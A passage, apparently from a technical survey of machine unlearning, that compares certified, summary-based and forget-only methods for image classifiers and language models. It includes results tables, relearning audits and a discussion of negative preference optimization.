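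WIN-U runs on non-convex losses, which the semi-definite program of Ahmed and colleagues was not designed for. However, no known bound guarantees that the network WIN-U produces will be close to a retrained one.

### A stored vector for each example

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* follows the training run, so it does not need to assume that training reached an optimum. For each example u, it estimates how the final weights would have differed if the same run, with the same starting weights and batch order, had left u out.

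Let d_t be this difference after t steps, starting from d_0 = 0. If the batch at step t does not contain u, the difference changes approximately to

d_(t+1) = (I − ηH_t) d_t,

where H_t is the average Hessian on the batch. If the batch does contain u, the method also adds (η/b)∇ℓ(w_t, u), where b is the batch size, to undo the push that u gave to the weights. The developer stores the final difference, a_u, as a vector with one entry per weight. To delete u, the operator adds a_u to the weights. The operator can delete several examples by adding their vectors, together or one request at a time.

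Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0 and the model trains once on 9, then 2, then 4, with a learning rate of 1/2. The weight moves to 4.5, then 3.25, then 3.625. Leaving out 9 changes the first step by −4.5, and each of the two later steps halves that difference, so the stored number is −1.125. Adding it to the final weight gives 2.5, the same result as training on 2 and then 4. The optimum for those two numbers is 3, but 2.5 is the correct result because the method is meant to reproduce a training run that stopped before reaching the optimum.

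Each step needs only Hessian-vector products. Older methods that store a Hessian cannot compute these products in advance, because nobody knows beforehand which examples people will ask to delete. The new method computes vectors for every example in advance. This takes time proportional to n²d for n examples and d weights, but each deletion then takes milliseconds.

Storing the vectors for ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 2.2 terabytes, about 14,000 times as much space as the images themselves. The method also has to track the training run, so a developer can add it to a finished model only if that run was recorded or is repeated.

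The paper states that its guarantee covers non-convex losses. However, its comparison with earlier methods gives an error that shrinks as ρⁿ, for some ρ below 1, under the same conditions on the loss as those methods, including convexity. Where the loss has negative curvature, multiplying by I − ηH_t enlarges the difference in some directions, along with any error in it. The sums also ignore interactions between deleted examples, because the method computes each vector from a run that included all the others.

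### DISCERN and repeated deletions

Small errors can accumulate when a model undergoes many deletions, such as twenty in a row. DISCERN, a method for removing classes one at a time, stores a description of each class rather than of the loss. Before any deletion request, the developer passes the training images through the network, records their embeddings, and fits a probability distribution to the embeddings of each class. The developer can then delete both the images and the embeddings.

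The candidate distributions include the Gaussian, two with heavier tails, and two directional distributions, which describe directions from a central point. In both transformers that Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested, embeddings lay close to a sphere and clustered around one direction per class, so the procedure chose directional distributions for every class. In the convolutional networks, it mostly chose Gaussians on CIFAR-10.

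When an unlearning request arrives, DISCERN draws 1,000 synthetic embeddings from the distributions of the classes to keep. It feeds these directly into the final classifier and trains the classifier to label them correctly, while the images to be forgotten pass through the whole network. DISCERN has two losses for forgetting. The *margin loss* pushes the true class's score at least 10 below the highest other score, and the *confidence loss* makes the predictions on the images to be forgotten uniform over the remaining classes.

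Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues removed the same 20 classes of CIFAR-100 all at once and one by one. The table compares DISCERN's percentage accuracy on test pictures with that of four other methods. The label-free SSD and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also store an importance score for each weight. Random labels and DELETE, which trains the model towards its own original outputs with the forgotten class masked out, store nothing.

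| | Transformer, at once: retain | Transformer, at once: forget | Transformer, one by one: retain | Transformer, one by one: forget | ResNet-18, at once: retain | ResNet-18, at once: forget | ResNet-18, one by one: retain | ResNet-18, one by one: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 86.4 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| DISCERN, confidence loss | 85.8 | 23.1 | 78.3 | 18.2 | 48.6 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
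| DISCERN, margin loss | 71.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| SSD without labels | 85.0 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 68.3 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| EWC | 73.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 61.0 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| Random labels | 84.3 | 0.1 | 65.2 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 1.1 |
| DELETE | 84.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 79.0 | 0.5 | 18.6 | 9.6 |

When all the classes were deleted at once, DELETE, which stores no summary, did best. When they were deleted one by one, it destroyed the accuracy of both models. With the confidence loss, DISCERN kept most of the transformer's accuracy through all 20 deletions, but the share of forgotten pictures the model recognised rose from 2.7% after five deletions to 18.2% after twenty. With random labels, the model recognised none of the forgotten pictures, but its accuracy on the remaining classes was 13 points lower. An operator who has to honour deletion requests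 might reasonably prefer random labels.

DISCERN's clearest success was on Swin-T, a transformer that processes images in local windows. After 20 separate deletions, DISCERN had 75.1% retain accuracy and 0.1% forget accuracy, while random labels had only 36.3% retain accuracy. On ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, every method lost much of the model's accuracy or failed to forget, and random labels did better than DISCERN.

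The failures may occur because the synthetic embeddings protect only the classifier. DISCERN also trains the last stage of the network that produces the embeddings, and only the forget loss acts on that stage. The real embeddings of retained pictures can therefore drift away from the stored distributions, which DISCERN fits once and never updates. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

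They tested whether the choice of distribution matters by comparing it with using a Gaussian for every class. In sequences of deletions with the confidence loss, choosing a distribution for each class lowered forget accuracy by an average of 8.6 points and raised retain accuracy by 4.1. In single deletions, choosing a distribution for each class did worse than the Gaussian, with forget accuracy 10.7 points higher. With the margin loss, the choice made almost no difference in either case.

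### What the summaries cost and what they may reveal

The next table compares storage for ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with four bytes per stored number. The figure for DISCERN assumes a full covariance matrix for each class.

| | Stored numbers | Size | When the developer computes them | What the operator can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | One score per weight | 44 MB | After training | Examples or classes, up to a limited share of the data |
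| WIN-U, uncompressed | Curvature for each pair of weights | 484 TB | After training | Examples or classes |
| *Hessian-Free* method | One vector per example | 2.2 TB | During training | Examples or classes |
| DISCERN | One distribution per class | 10 MB | After training | Whole classes |
| Training pictures | | 154 MB | | |

Smaller summaries are not always more private. An SSD score averages squared derivatives over the whole training set, so it is hard to trace to one picture. DISCERN's distributions are smaller than SSD's scores, but they can describe one person's face, as can SCAR's class statistics. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues reject kernel density estimates, which place a small Gaussian on every embedding, because anyone with the estimate could recover the embeddings.

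The per-example vectors reveal the most about the training data. In a linear model with a squared loss, the gradient on an example is a multiple of that example's feature vector. If the model trains in a single pass with one example per step, the vector stored for the last example is such a multiple, so it reveals the example's features up to scale. In a deep network the relation is less direct, but each vector still belongs to one identifiable record.

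Unlearning also has to remove the deleted examples from the summaries. SSD keeps using scores that include the forgotten examples, and the per-example vectors of the remaining people come from a training run that included the deleted examples. WIN-U can replace its stored curvature H with H − H_f, which it also needs for the next request, although the model's weights have changed since the developer computed H. The operator must then destroy the old curvature. In linear regression, removing one example x changes the curvature by xxᵀ, so anyone with both versions could subtract them and recover x up to its sign.

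Depending on the model, these methods either avoid retained data or merely compress them. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, the operator can delete 9 exactly using the trained value 5 and the stored curvature 3, and cannot tell from the curvature whether the other numbers were 2 and 4. For linear regression with d weights, d(d + 1)/2 stored numbers are enough, however many examples there were, so the summary is a real alternative to keeping the data. In a deep network the curvature changes as the weights move, so a summary computed at one set of weights becomes less accurate with every deletion. The method that follows the whole training run needs far more storage than the data themselves. Radić and colleagues prove that some such information has to remain, either in a store or in the model itself.

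## Forget-only methods for image classifiers, and whether the forgetting lasts

Forget-only methods need only the trained model and the forget set, not the stored summaries that SSD, WIN-U and DISCERN need. If a forget-only method works on ResNets and transformers, Rachapudi and colleagues are wrong that unlearning in non-convex classifiers requires retained data.

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget-only method, but its loss is unbounded and it often ruins the model. Newer methods use gentler losses. JiT and MU-Mis make the model less sensitive to small changes in the forget images, while Boundary Shrink, DELETE and RKLU train the model towards new outputs on those images.

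### Lowering the model's sensitivity

Foster and colleagues, who also developed SSD, introduced JiT ("Just in Time") in 2024. For a forget picture x and a small random change ξ to its pixels, JiT lowers

‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖ / ‖ξ‖,

where f(x) is the network's output. The ratio is large if a small change to the picture moves the output a long way. It can't fall below zero, so training cannot push it down without end. But a network that ignored its input would also score zero, so the operator still has to stop before the damage spreads.

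Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, give a theoretical reason for lowering sensitivity. Let g(x) be the derivatives of the network's outputs on x with respect to its weights, and let e_i be the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to the outputs. One training step with learning rate η changes the output on any picture x by about

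−η Σ_i g(x)ᵀ g(x_i) e_i.

The derivative of this expression with respect to x is the sensitivity that the step adds at x. The derivative with respect to x_i shows how the learned function would differ if training picture i had been slightly different, which serves as a measure of that picture's contribution. When x is the training picture x_i, the same term appears in both derivatives. The trained model's sensitivity at a training picture is therefore the sum of that picture's contribution, the untrained network's sensitivity, and terms from all the other training pictures.

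Cheng and colleagues argue that the last two parts are small. In their measurements, sensitivity was around 10⁻⁴ before training and in the thousands afterwards, so the untrained network adds almost nothing. They use a small example network to argue that the other part is small too. This argument is weaker, because a class may contain thousands of similar pictures, and many small terms can add up.

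They also found that training raises the sensitivity of a picture's true class score, f_c, much more than that of the other classes' scores, f_c′. Their method, MU-Mis, trains on the forget set to reduce the gap

‖∇_x f_c(x)‖ − ‖∇_x f_c′(x)‖.

Neither JiT nor MU-Mis could target a single example in a linear classifier, where the score for class c is f_c(x) = w_c·x and its gradient with respect to x is w_c for every picture. MU-Mis would weaken the whole class no matter which picture someone wanted to delete, and JiT would shrink all the weights. In a deep network the gradient differs between pictures, so both methods depend on the same non-linearity that makes the loss non-convex and the Newton step unreliable.

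Cheng and colleagues tested MU-Mis on three unlearning tasks and six datasets. They report that it performs on par with the best of six methods that use retained data, and much better than four that do not. They call it the first method to match methods that use retained data without using that data itself. This claim still needs outside confirmation, since three later comparisons, in the DELETE and RKLU papers and a 2026 relearning audit, leave MU-Mis out.

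### Giving the forget pictures new targets

Boundary Shrink, from 2023, uses an adversarial attack to find the wrong class nearest to each forget picture, and trains the model to give that class as the answer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, explain what such a label leaves out. Let p be the target probabilities for a forget picture, q the model's probabilities, and u the class to forget. The divergence between them splits into two parts:

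KL(p ‖ q) = KL([p_u, 1 − p_u] ‖ [q_u, 1 − q_u]) + (1 − p_u) KL(p̂ ‖ q̂),

where p̂ and q̂ are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1. The first part controls how much probability the forgotten class gets. The second controls how the model ranks the other classes. A single wrong label puts all of p̂ on one class, which discards what the model had learned about the picture's resemblance to the rest.

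Their method, DELETE, keeps that information. It takes the original model's probabilities p⁰, sets the forgotten class to zero, and rescales the others:

p_u = 0, and p_k = p⁰_k / (1 − p⁰_u) for every other class k.

It then trains the model on the forget set to minimise KL(p ‖ q). Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, in *RKLU* (2026), use the same loss with a different target. They divide the forgotten class's probability equally among the other K − 1 classes:

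p_u = 0, and p_k = p⁰_k + p⁰_u / (K − 1).

Suppose the original model gives a cat picture probabilities of 72.7% for cat, 26.8% for dog and 0.5% for truck. DELETE's target is 98.2% dog and 1.8% truck, so dog remains about 55 times as probable as truck. RKLU's target is 63.1% dog and 36.9% truck, which keeps their order but not their ratio. The two targets differ more for real training pictures, because a trained network often gives the true class more than 99%. RKLU's target is then nearly uniform over the other classes, while DELETE enlarges the small differences between their probabilities.

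An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that these small differences matter. They flattened DELETE's target in steps while removing one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, and retain accuracy fell from 95.03% to 76.92%, then to 30.38% and 18.81%. RKLU's nearly flat targets should lower retain accuracy in a similar way, yet Kumar and colleagues report good retention with them. The learning rates may explain the disagreement. A flatter target requires larger changes to the model, so a learning rate that suits DELETE could be too high for a flatter target.

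### Results for whole classes

The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results for removing one class from ResNet-18. Accuracies are percentages on test pictures, and "attack" is the percentage of forget-set pictures that a membership inference attack still identifies as training data. SCRUB, SalUn and Bad Teacher use retained data except where stated.

| | CIFAR-10: retain | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-10: attack | CIFAR-100: retain | CIFAR-100: forget | CIFAR-100: attack |
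|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.31 | 97.00 | 99.08 | 77.79 | 67.00 | 98.00 |
| Retrained reference | 95.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 77.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 94.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 77.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bad Teacher | 94.98 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 77.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SalUn | 93.91 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 74.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bad Teacher without retained data | 87.13 | 18.80 | 0.52 | 71.38 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
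| SalUn without retained data | 70.18 | 10.50 | 11.70 | 59.73 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| DELETE | 95.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 76.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Boundary Shrink | 84.56 | 4.50 | 0.22 | 68.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.52 | 7.20 | 7.44 | 70.66 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

On CIFAR-10, DELETE matches the methods that use retained data, and on CIFAR-100 it is about a point behind the best of them. SalUn loses 24 points of retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 when run without retained data. So the established methods depend on retained data, but a method designed for the forget-only setting can work without it when the task is to forget a whole class.

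DELETE also performed well when it removed 20 classes of CIFAR-100 at once, with 79.30% retain accuracy and 1.20% forget accuracy, compared with 80.35% and 0% for the reference. No other forget-only method in that test kept more than 65% retain accuracy. But when Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested removing classes one after another, DELETE had destroyed both a transformer and a ResNet-18 after 20 deletions.

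Zhou and colleagues searched for each method's best learning rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻². Someone without the retained images would have trouble doing the same, because they couldn't measure retain accuracy. This is less of a problem for DELETE than for the other methods. At one fixed learning rate, DELETE worked well for every number of classes that Zhou and colleagues removed, while all the other methods lost retain accuracy or failed to forget.

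DELETE was also tested on two transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With one class removed, its retain accuracy was 77.21% on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, compared with 76.44% for the reference. On Swin-T it was 83.09%, compared with 82.77%. Forget accuracy was zero on both. The tests did not include methods that use retained data.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) makes that comparison, mostly on stronger models. The table gives the paper's retain accuracies on test images after one class is removed, averaged over ten choices of class. Average forget accuracy was below 10% in every case. SalUn and Bad Teacher use retained data in these experiments.

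| | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 98.41 | 87.30 | 88.15 | 82.61 | 88.44 | 86.18 |
| SalUn | 98.08 | 87.50 | 88.53 | 83.39 | 87.89 | 84.90 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.16 | 87.71 | 89.20 | 81.14 | 88.57 | 85.91 |
| DELETE | 97.16 | 83.78 | 88.56 | 83.40 | 87.64 | 85.76 |
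| Random labels | 97.67 | 82.28 | 87.88 | 73.93 | 87.19 | 84.75 |
| Gradient ascent | 94.70 | 84.38 | 87.15 | 79.41 | 85.79 | 84.54 |

DELETE also works on transformers. It comes within 1.3 points of the reference in five of the six settings, but falls 3.5 points short on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, where the methods that use the retained data lose nothing.

More surprisingly, plain gradient ascent stays within four points of the reference throughout. It leaves ViT-B/16 with 87.15% retain accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet here, whereas Kumar and colleagues got 0.5% with the same network and dataset. The learning rate and stopping point probably account for most of the difference. Gradient ascent is a poor baseline unless someone has tuned it, and a new method's lead over it may reflect little more than carefully chosen settings.

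There is less evidence for JiT and RKLU. The next table shows Kumar and colleagues' results as percentages. The class experiment removes one Tiny-ImageNet class, and the sub-class experiment removes one kind of picture from a CIFAR-100 group, where the model only has to name the group. In the class experiment, all methods reduced forget accuracy to 4% or less.

| | Class, ResNet-18: retain | Class, ViT-B/16: retain | Sub-class, ResNet-18: retain | Sub-class, ResNet-18: forget | Sub-class, ResNet-18: attack | Sub-class, ViT-B/16: retain | Sub-class, ViT-B/16: forget | Sub-class, ViT-B/16: attack |
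|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.21 | 85.28 | 79.13 | 85 | 98.8 | 94.36 | 96 | 84.8 |
| Retrained reference | 66.34 | 80.20 | 82.91 | 2 | 14.0 | 94.87 | 11 | 0.0 |
| JiT | 52.00 | 83.26 | 66.19 | 4 | 22.8 | 89.22 | 2 | 28.2 |
| Boundary Shrink | 57.21 | 84.06 | 71.04 | 13 | 24.4 | 94.20 | 4 | 4.8 |
| RKLU | 66.47 | 84.07 | 72.98 | 4 | 22.0 | 90.59 | 0 | 1.6 |

RKLU appears to match or beat retraining in the class experiment, but the retrained models used as the reference are suspiciously weak. Leaving out one class of 200 should hardly affect the others, yet the retrained models are four to five points worse than the originals, perhaps because they trained for too short a time. Measured against the original model, RKLU lost 3.7 points on ResNet-18 and JiT lost 18. On the transformer, each lost about two points or less. In the sub-class experiment on ResNet-18, where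 the model must still recognize closely related pictures, every forget-only method fell about ten points or more below the reference. Kumar and colleagues did not compare RKLU with any method that uses retained data.

### Results for scattered examples

DELETE's target gives the forgotten class a probability of zero. That suits class unlearning but not random-sample unlearning, where the reference model, retrained without the deleted pictures, still classifies most of them correctly. Zhou and colleagues present DELETE as a method for forgetting whole classes.

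RKLU has the same target for the true class, but Kumar and colleagues also tried it on random samples from CIFAR-10. The table shows their ResNet-18 accuracies in percent.

| | 100 pictures: test | 100 pictures: forget | 500 pictures: test | 500 pictures: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.32 | 100.00 | 95.32 | 99.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.34 | 98.00 | 76.76 | 73.48 |
| JiT | 94.87 | 98.00 | 80.82 | 78.73 |
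| RKLU | 93.60 | 95.00 | 82.49 | 80.42 |

The experiments include no retrained reference model, but its accuracies are easy to estimate. Retraining without 500 of the 50,000 pictures should leave test accuracy near 95%, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures should be about the same, because the retrained model has never seen them. RKLU comes close to this when forgetting 100 pictures. With 500, all three methods lose at least 12 points of test accuracy, so their lower accuracy on the forgotten pictures mostly reflects damage to the whole model. On MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, RKLU's test accuracy fell from 94.23% to 70.21%, ten points below that of gradient ascent.

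These failures occurred when the methods tried to forget 1% of the training data. SCAR removed 10% with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but it used photographs from other datasets to protect the rest of the model. The forget-only results are therefore strong evidence that a model can forget whole classes without retained data, but weak evidence that it can forget scattered examples, as it would have to when one customer among many asks for deletion.

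### A class that is hidden from the classifier

Low forget accuracy may mean that the network's features no longer distinguish the class, or only that its final layer no longer names it.

Gao and colleagues tested the second possibility by freezing every layer except the last during unlearning. With ResNet-18 and one class of CIFAR-10, SCRUB, SalUn and random labels all reached zero forget accuracy this way and kept retain accuracy above 93%, slightly better than when the whole network was edited. The usual accuracy measures can therefore look perfect even when the features have not changed.

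A pattern called neural collapse may explain why this is so easy. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their mean, μ_k, and the final layer's weight vector for the class, w_k, points in the same direction. Gao and colleagues prove that if the means stay fixed and each class's features have fully collapsed, a gradient ascent objective ends with

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k

for the forgotten class, where γ is between 0 and 1. The vector now points directly away from the pictures it used to recognise. The class keeps its own tight cluster of features, and a new weight vector could pick it out again.

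They looked for such clusters with a linear probe, a new final layer trained on labelled pictures of all the classes with the features frozen. After the full versions of random labels and SalUn removed one CIFAR-10 class, the probe recognised about 92.5% of that class's pictures, compared with 94.02% for the original model. After SCRUB, it recognised 74.79%.

But the retrained reference scored 77.35% on the same test, even though it was trained without the class, because features learned from other animals and vehicles also help separate new ones. On one class of CIFAR-100, the reference scored 85.20%, higher than any unlearned model. Probing accuracy is therefore evidence of a remaining trace of the deleted data only when it exceeds the reference's. The difference was about 15 points for random labels and SalUn on CIFAR-10 and negative for SCRUB.

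Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that ties each weight vector to its class's mean features, so that unlearning cannot work just by turning the vector away from them. Computing those means for the retained classes requires retained data. The remedy also makes forgetting much harder: when it was applied to random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, the model still recognised 80.70% of the forgotten class. UNSIR gave the best result, with 12.91% forget accuracy and 31.16% under the probe. The random-label version scored 85.71% under the CIFAR-10 probe, eight points above the retrained reference, although Gao and colleagues write that their versions consistently leave less information in the features than that reference does.

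### Relearning the class without any pictures

A linear probe uses labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so it may reteach the network that class. Dehghani and colleagues designed the Source-Free Relearning Audit (SFRA) to avoid this. It builds its training data from the unlearned model and the identity of the forgotten class.

SFRA draws random vectors from a normal distribution, each as long as the network's feature vectors, and classifies them with the network's final layer. For CIFAR-10, it collects 500,000 vectors for each retained class. Of these, it keeps the labels of the 500 classified most confidently and relabels the 500 classified least confidently as the forgotten class. SFRA then trains only the final layer on the resulting 9,000 vectors and tests it on real pictures. Making the vectors takes less than two seconds.

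The least certain vectors lie near the boundaries between classes, where a suppressed class may also lie. A ResNet-18 unlearned with Bad Teacher had an average confidence of 26% on pictures of the forgotten class, compared with 96% on retained pictures it classified correctly.

Dehghani and colleagues also analyse a single training step. For a synthetic vector s with the forgotten label and the features z of a real forgotten picture, the step raises the forgotten class's score relative to class j by

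η (1 − p_f(s) + p_j(s)) s·z,

where p_f(s) and p_j(s) are the model's probabilities for the two classes. The step therefore tends to help if the synthetic vectors point, on average, in a similar direction to the real features. But this explains little of what the audit found. After Bad Teacher, the two averages pointed slightly away from each other for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the audit still recovered almost everything. The vectors that keep their labels and the many later steps must also matter.

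The Relearning Score (RS) combines the gain in forget accuracy with the accuracy kept on the other classes. With accuracies between 0 and 1, let R_f be the rise in forget accuracy and R_r be 1 minus any fall in retain accuracy. Then

RS = 2 R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r).

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SFRA raised DELETE's forget accuracy from zero to 95.19% on average, while retain accuracy fell from 94.97% to 90.82%. These averages give an RS of about 0.96. ΔRS subtracts the RS of a model retrained without the forgotten class, which removes the part of the recovery that any good set of features would allow.

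The table gives the highest RS and the highest ΔRS across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The last column gives the average forget accuracy (%) after the audit across all three networks and both CIFAR datasets, calculated from the individual results. Boundary Shrink has gaps because Dehghani and colleagues tested it only on ResNet-18. "Ascent with retained data" combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set.

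| | ResNet-18: RS | ResNet-18: ΔRS | ViT-B/16: RS | ViT-B/16: ΔRS | Swin-T: RS | Swin-T: ΔRS | Average forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.69 | | 0.57 | | 0.51 | | 27.7 |
| **Forget-only** | | | | | | | |
| DELETE | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 78.3 |
| Random labels | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 85.5 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.80 | 0.58 | | | | | |
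| Gradient ascent | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 57.8 |
| Cha and colleagues' method | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 51.9 |
| **With retained data** | | | | | | | |
| Bad Teacher | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 94.3 |
| SalUn | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 62.8 |
| SCRUB | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 35.5 |
| Ascent with retained data | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 28.4 |
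| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 23.8 |

DELETE's forgetting is mostly superficial by this measure. On Swin-T with CIFAR-100, the audit restored its forgotten classes to 96.90% on average, compared with 28.80% for the reference. DELETE's lowest score, on Swin-T with CIFAR-10, probably reflects the network more than the method. The CIFAR-10 network was less accurate than the CIFAR-100 network, even though CIFAR-100 is harder, which suggests that only the CIFAR-100 network began with pretrained features.

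The retrained model is a poor reference for the transformers on Tiny-ImageNet. The audit raised the retrained ViT-B/16's accuracy to 84.60% on a class it had supposedly never seen. If the network was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny-ImageNet, it had already been trained on those classes. DELETE's ΔRS was at most 0.24 in this setting, but that does not show deeper forgetting.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. When DELETE removed five classes of CIFAR-100 together, SFRA recovered none of them. An earlier attack, which uses five real pictures of each class, restored accuracy on the same model to 39%, so the model still contained information that SFRA had missed. The choice of random vectors also matters. For a class that Bad Teacher had removed from ResNet-18, recovery was 98.60% with the usual vectors and 0.10% with vectors of the same kind with their minus signs removed.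 Dehghani and colleagues also use a held-out validation set to decide when to stop the relearning. If that set contains real pictures, someone with only the model might recover somewhat less.

### Whether retained data make forgetting deeper

Forgotten classes can be recovered even when an unlearning method trains on the retained data. Bad Teacher uses these data, but its forgotten classes are easier to recover than those of any forget-only method. SalUn also uses them, and its forgotten classes are easier to recover, on average, than those of gradient ascent. If reversible forgetting is a reason to reject DELETE, it is also a reason to reject Bad Teacher and SalUn.

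Retained data seem to help some methods. The three methods with the lowest average recovery in the table all use them, and no forget-only method's average is close to the reference's. Adding retained data to gradient ascent lowered average recovery from 57.8% to 28.4%, and reduced recovery in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. SalUn, which adds a mask and retained data to random labels, averaged 62.8%, compared with 85.5% for random labels alone, and had less recovery in five of the six combinations. In both comparisons, the methods also differ in their settings, so the retained data may not account for the whole gap.

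One likely reason is that a method with retained data can disturb the features without damaging the rest of the model. Dehghani and colleagues plotted the features of a ResNet-18 that had forgotten one CIFAR-10 class. Ascent with retained data had scattered the forgotten images among several other classes, whereas after Bad Teacher they still formed one compact group. A forget-only method has no retained data to repair such a disturbance, so it does best by changing the features as little as possible. DELETE does this deliberately by preserving the original model's ranking of the other classes, but the remaining features can also support the class it was meant to remove.

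Zhou and colleagues anticipated part of this worry. They froze DELETE's final layer, so that the features had to change, and still got zero forget accuracy and 95.44% retain accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the features of the forgotten images could have moved as a group to a region that the frozen layer assigns to other classes, and a retrained final layer could learn to recognize them there. Nobody has run the relearning audit on this version of DELETE.

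## Language models trained to forget without retained text

A large language model trains on trillions of words of web text, and nearly all of that text belongs to the retain set. Few people who want to edit such a model have the text, and training on all of it again would take about as much compute as retraining. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes that storage, privacy and access limits often make the complete retain set unavailable. Language-model methods that are said to use a retain set therefore usually use a small sample or a substitute. Forget-only methods try to use neither.

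### What stands in for the retain set

The substitute for the retained text often combines text close to the forget set with general text. For WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses harmless academic writing as the close text and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the general text. These sets are small. *CURaTE* (2026) lists between 150 and 3,800 retained examples for each of four benchmarks, and notes that an operator with an urgent deletion request may not have time to collect good ones. The forget set may also be a substitute. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) explains that when the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge, the forget text only approximates that field.

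TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is an exception. It has 200 authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Researchers fine-tune an existing model on all 4,000 pairs and then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They have the whole retain set from fine-tuning, but not the text from which the model first learned English and history. TOFU therefore also tests the model on real authors and world facts.

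Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref the same for the original model. There are two common ways to use retained text:

Retain loss: the average of −log π_θ(y|x).

Drift penalty: the average of KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first is ordinary training on the retained answers. The second keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to what they were, even if those predictions were wrong.

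Even a small sample of retained text helps a great deal. *FIT to Forget* (2026) put Llama-2-7B-chat through 300 deletion requests. After gradient ascent alone, the model scored 27.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When ordinary training on retained text was added, it scored 41.00% on MMLU and 19.99% on GSM8K, compared with 47.25% and 27.29% for the reference. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) suggests that a gap remains because a small sample cannot represent everything the model knows, and the model loses most of what the sample doesn't cover.

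### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, changed the forget loss instead. Their method, NPO, comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. NPO treats each forget answer as the rejected half of a pair and leaves out the preferred half. The two losses to minimise are

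Gradient ascent: the average of log π_θ(y|x).

NPO: (2/β) times the average of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β).

Both fall as the forget answer becomes less likely. The first can fall for ever, while the second cannot go below zero. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of the ascent loss with each example multiplied by a weight

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

At the start the two models are the same and W is 1, so the first NPO step is a gradient ascent step. Suppose β = 1 and the answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was. Then W is about 0.02, and that example contributes almost nothing to the weight update, whereas gradient ascent would still apply its full gradient. With β = 0.1, W would be 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words),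 a 20-token answer becomes a hundred times less likely when each token loses only about a fifth of its probability.

For logistic regression with forget examples that have little in common, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO therefore slows the damage to the model but doesn't stop it, and its loss has no term for preserving the knowledge that should stay. It is a forget-only method because it needs only the forget set and a copy of the original model.

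On TOFU, "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. A value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between them. With 1% of authors to forget, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then collapsed. With 5%, only versions of NPO exceeded 0.05. With 10%, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility, which TOFU measures as a combined score for retained authors, real authors and world facts.

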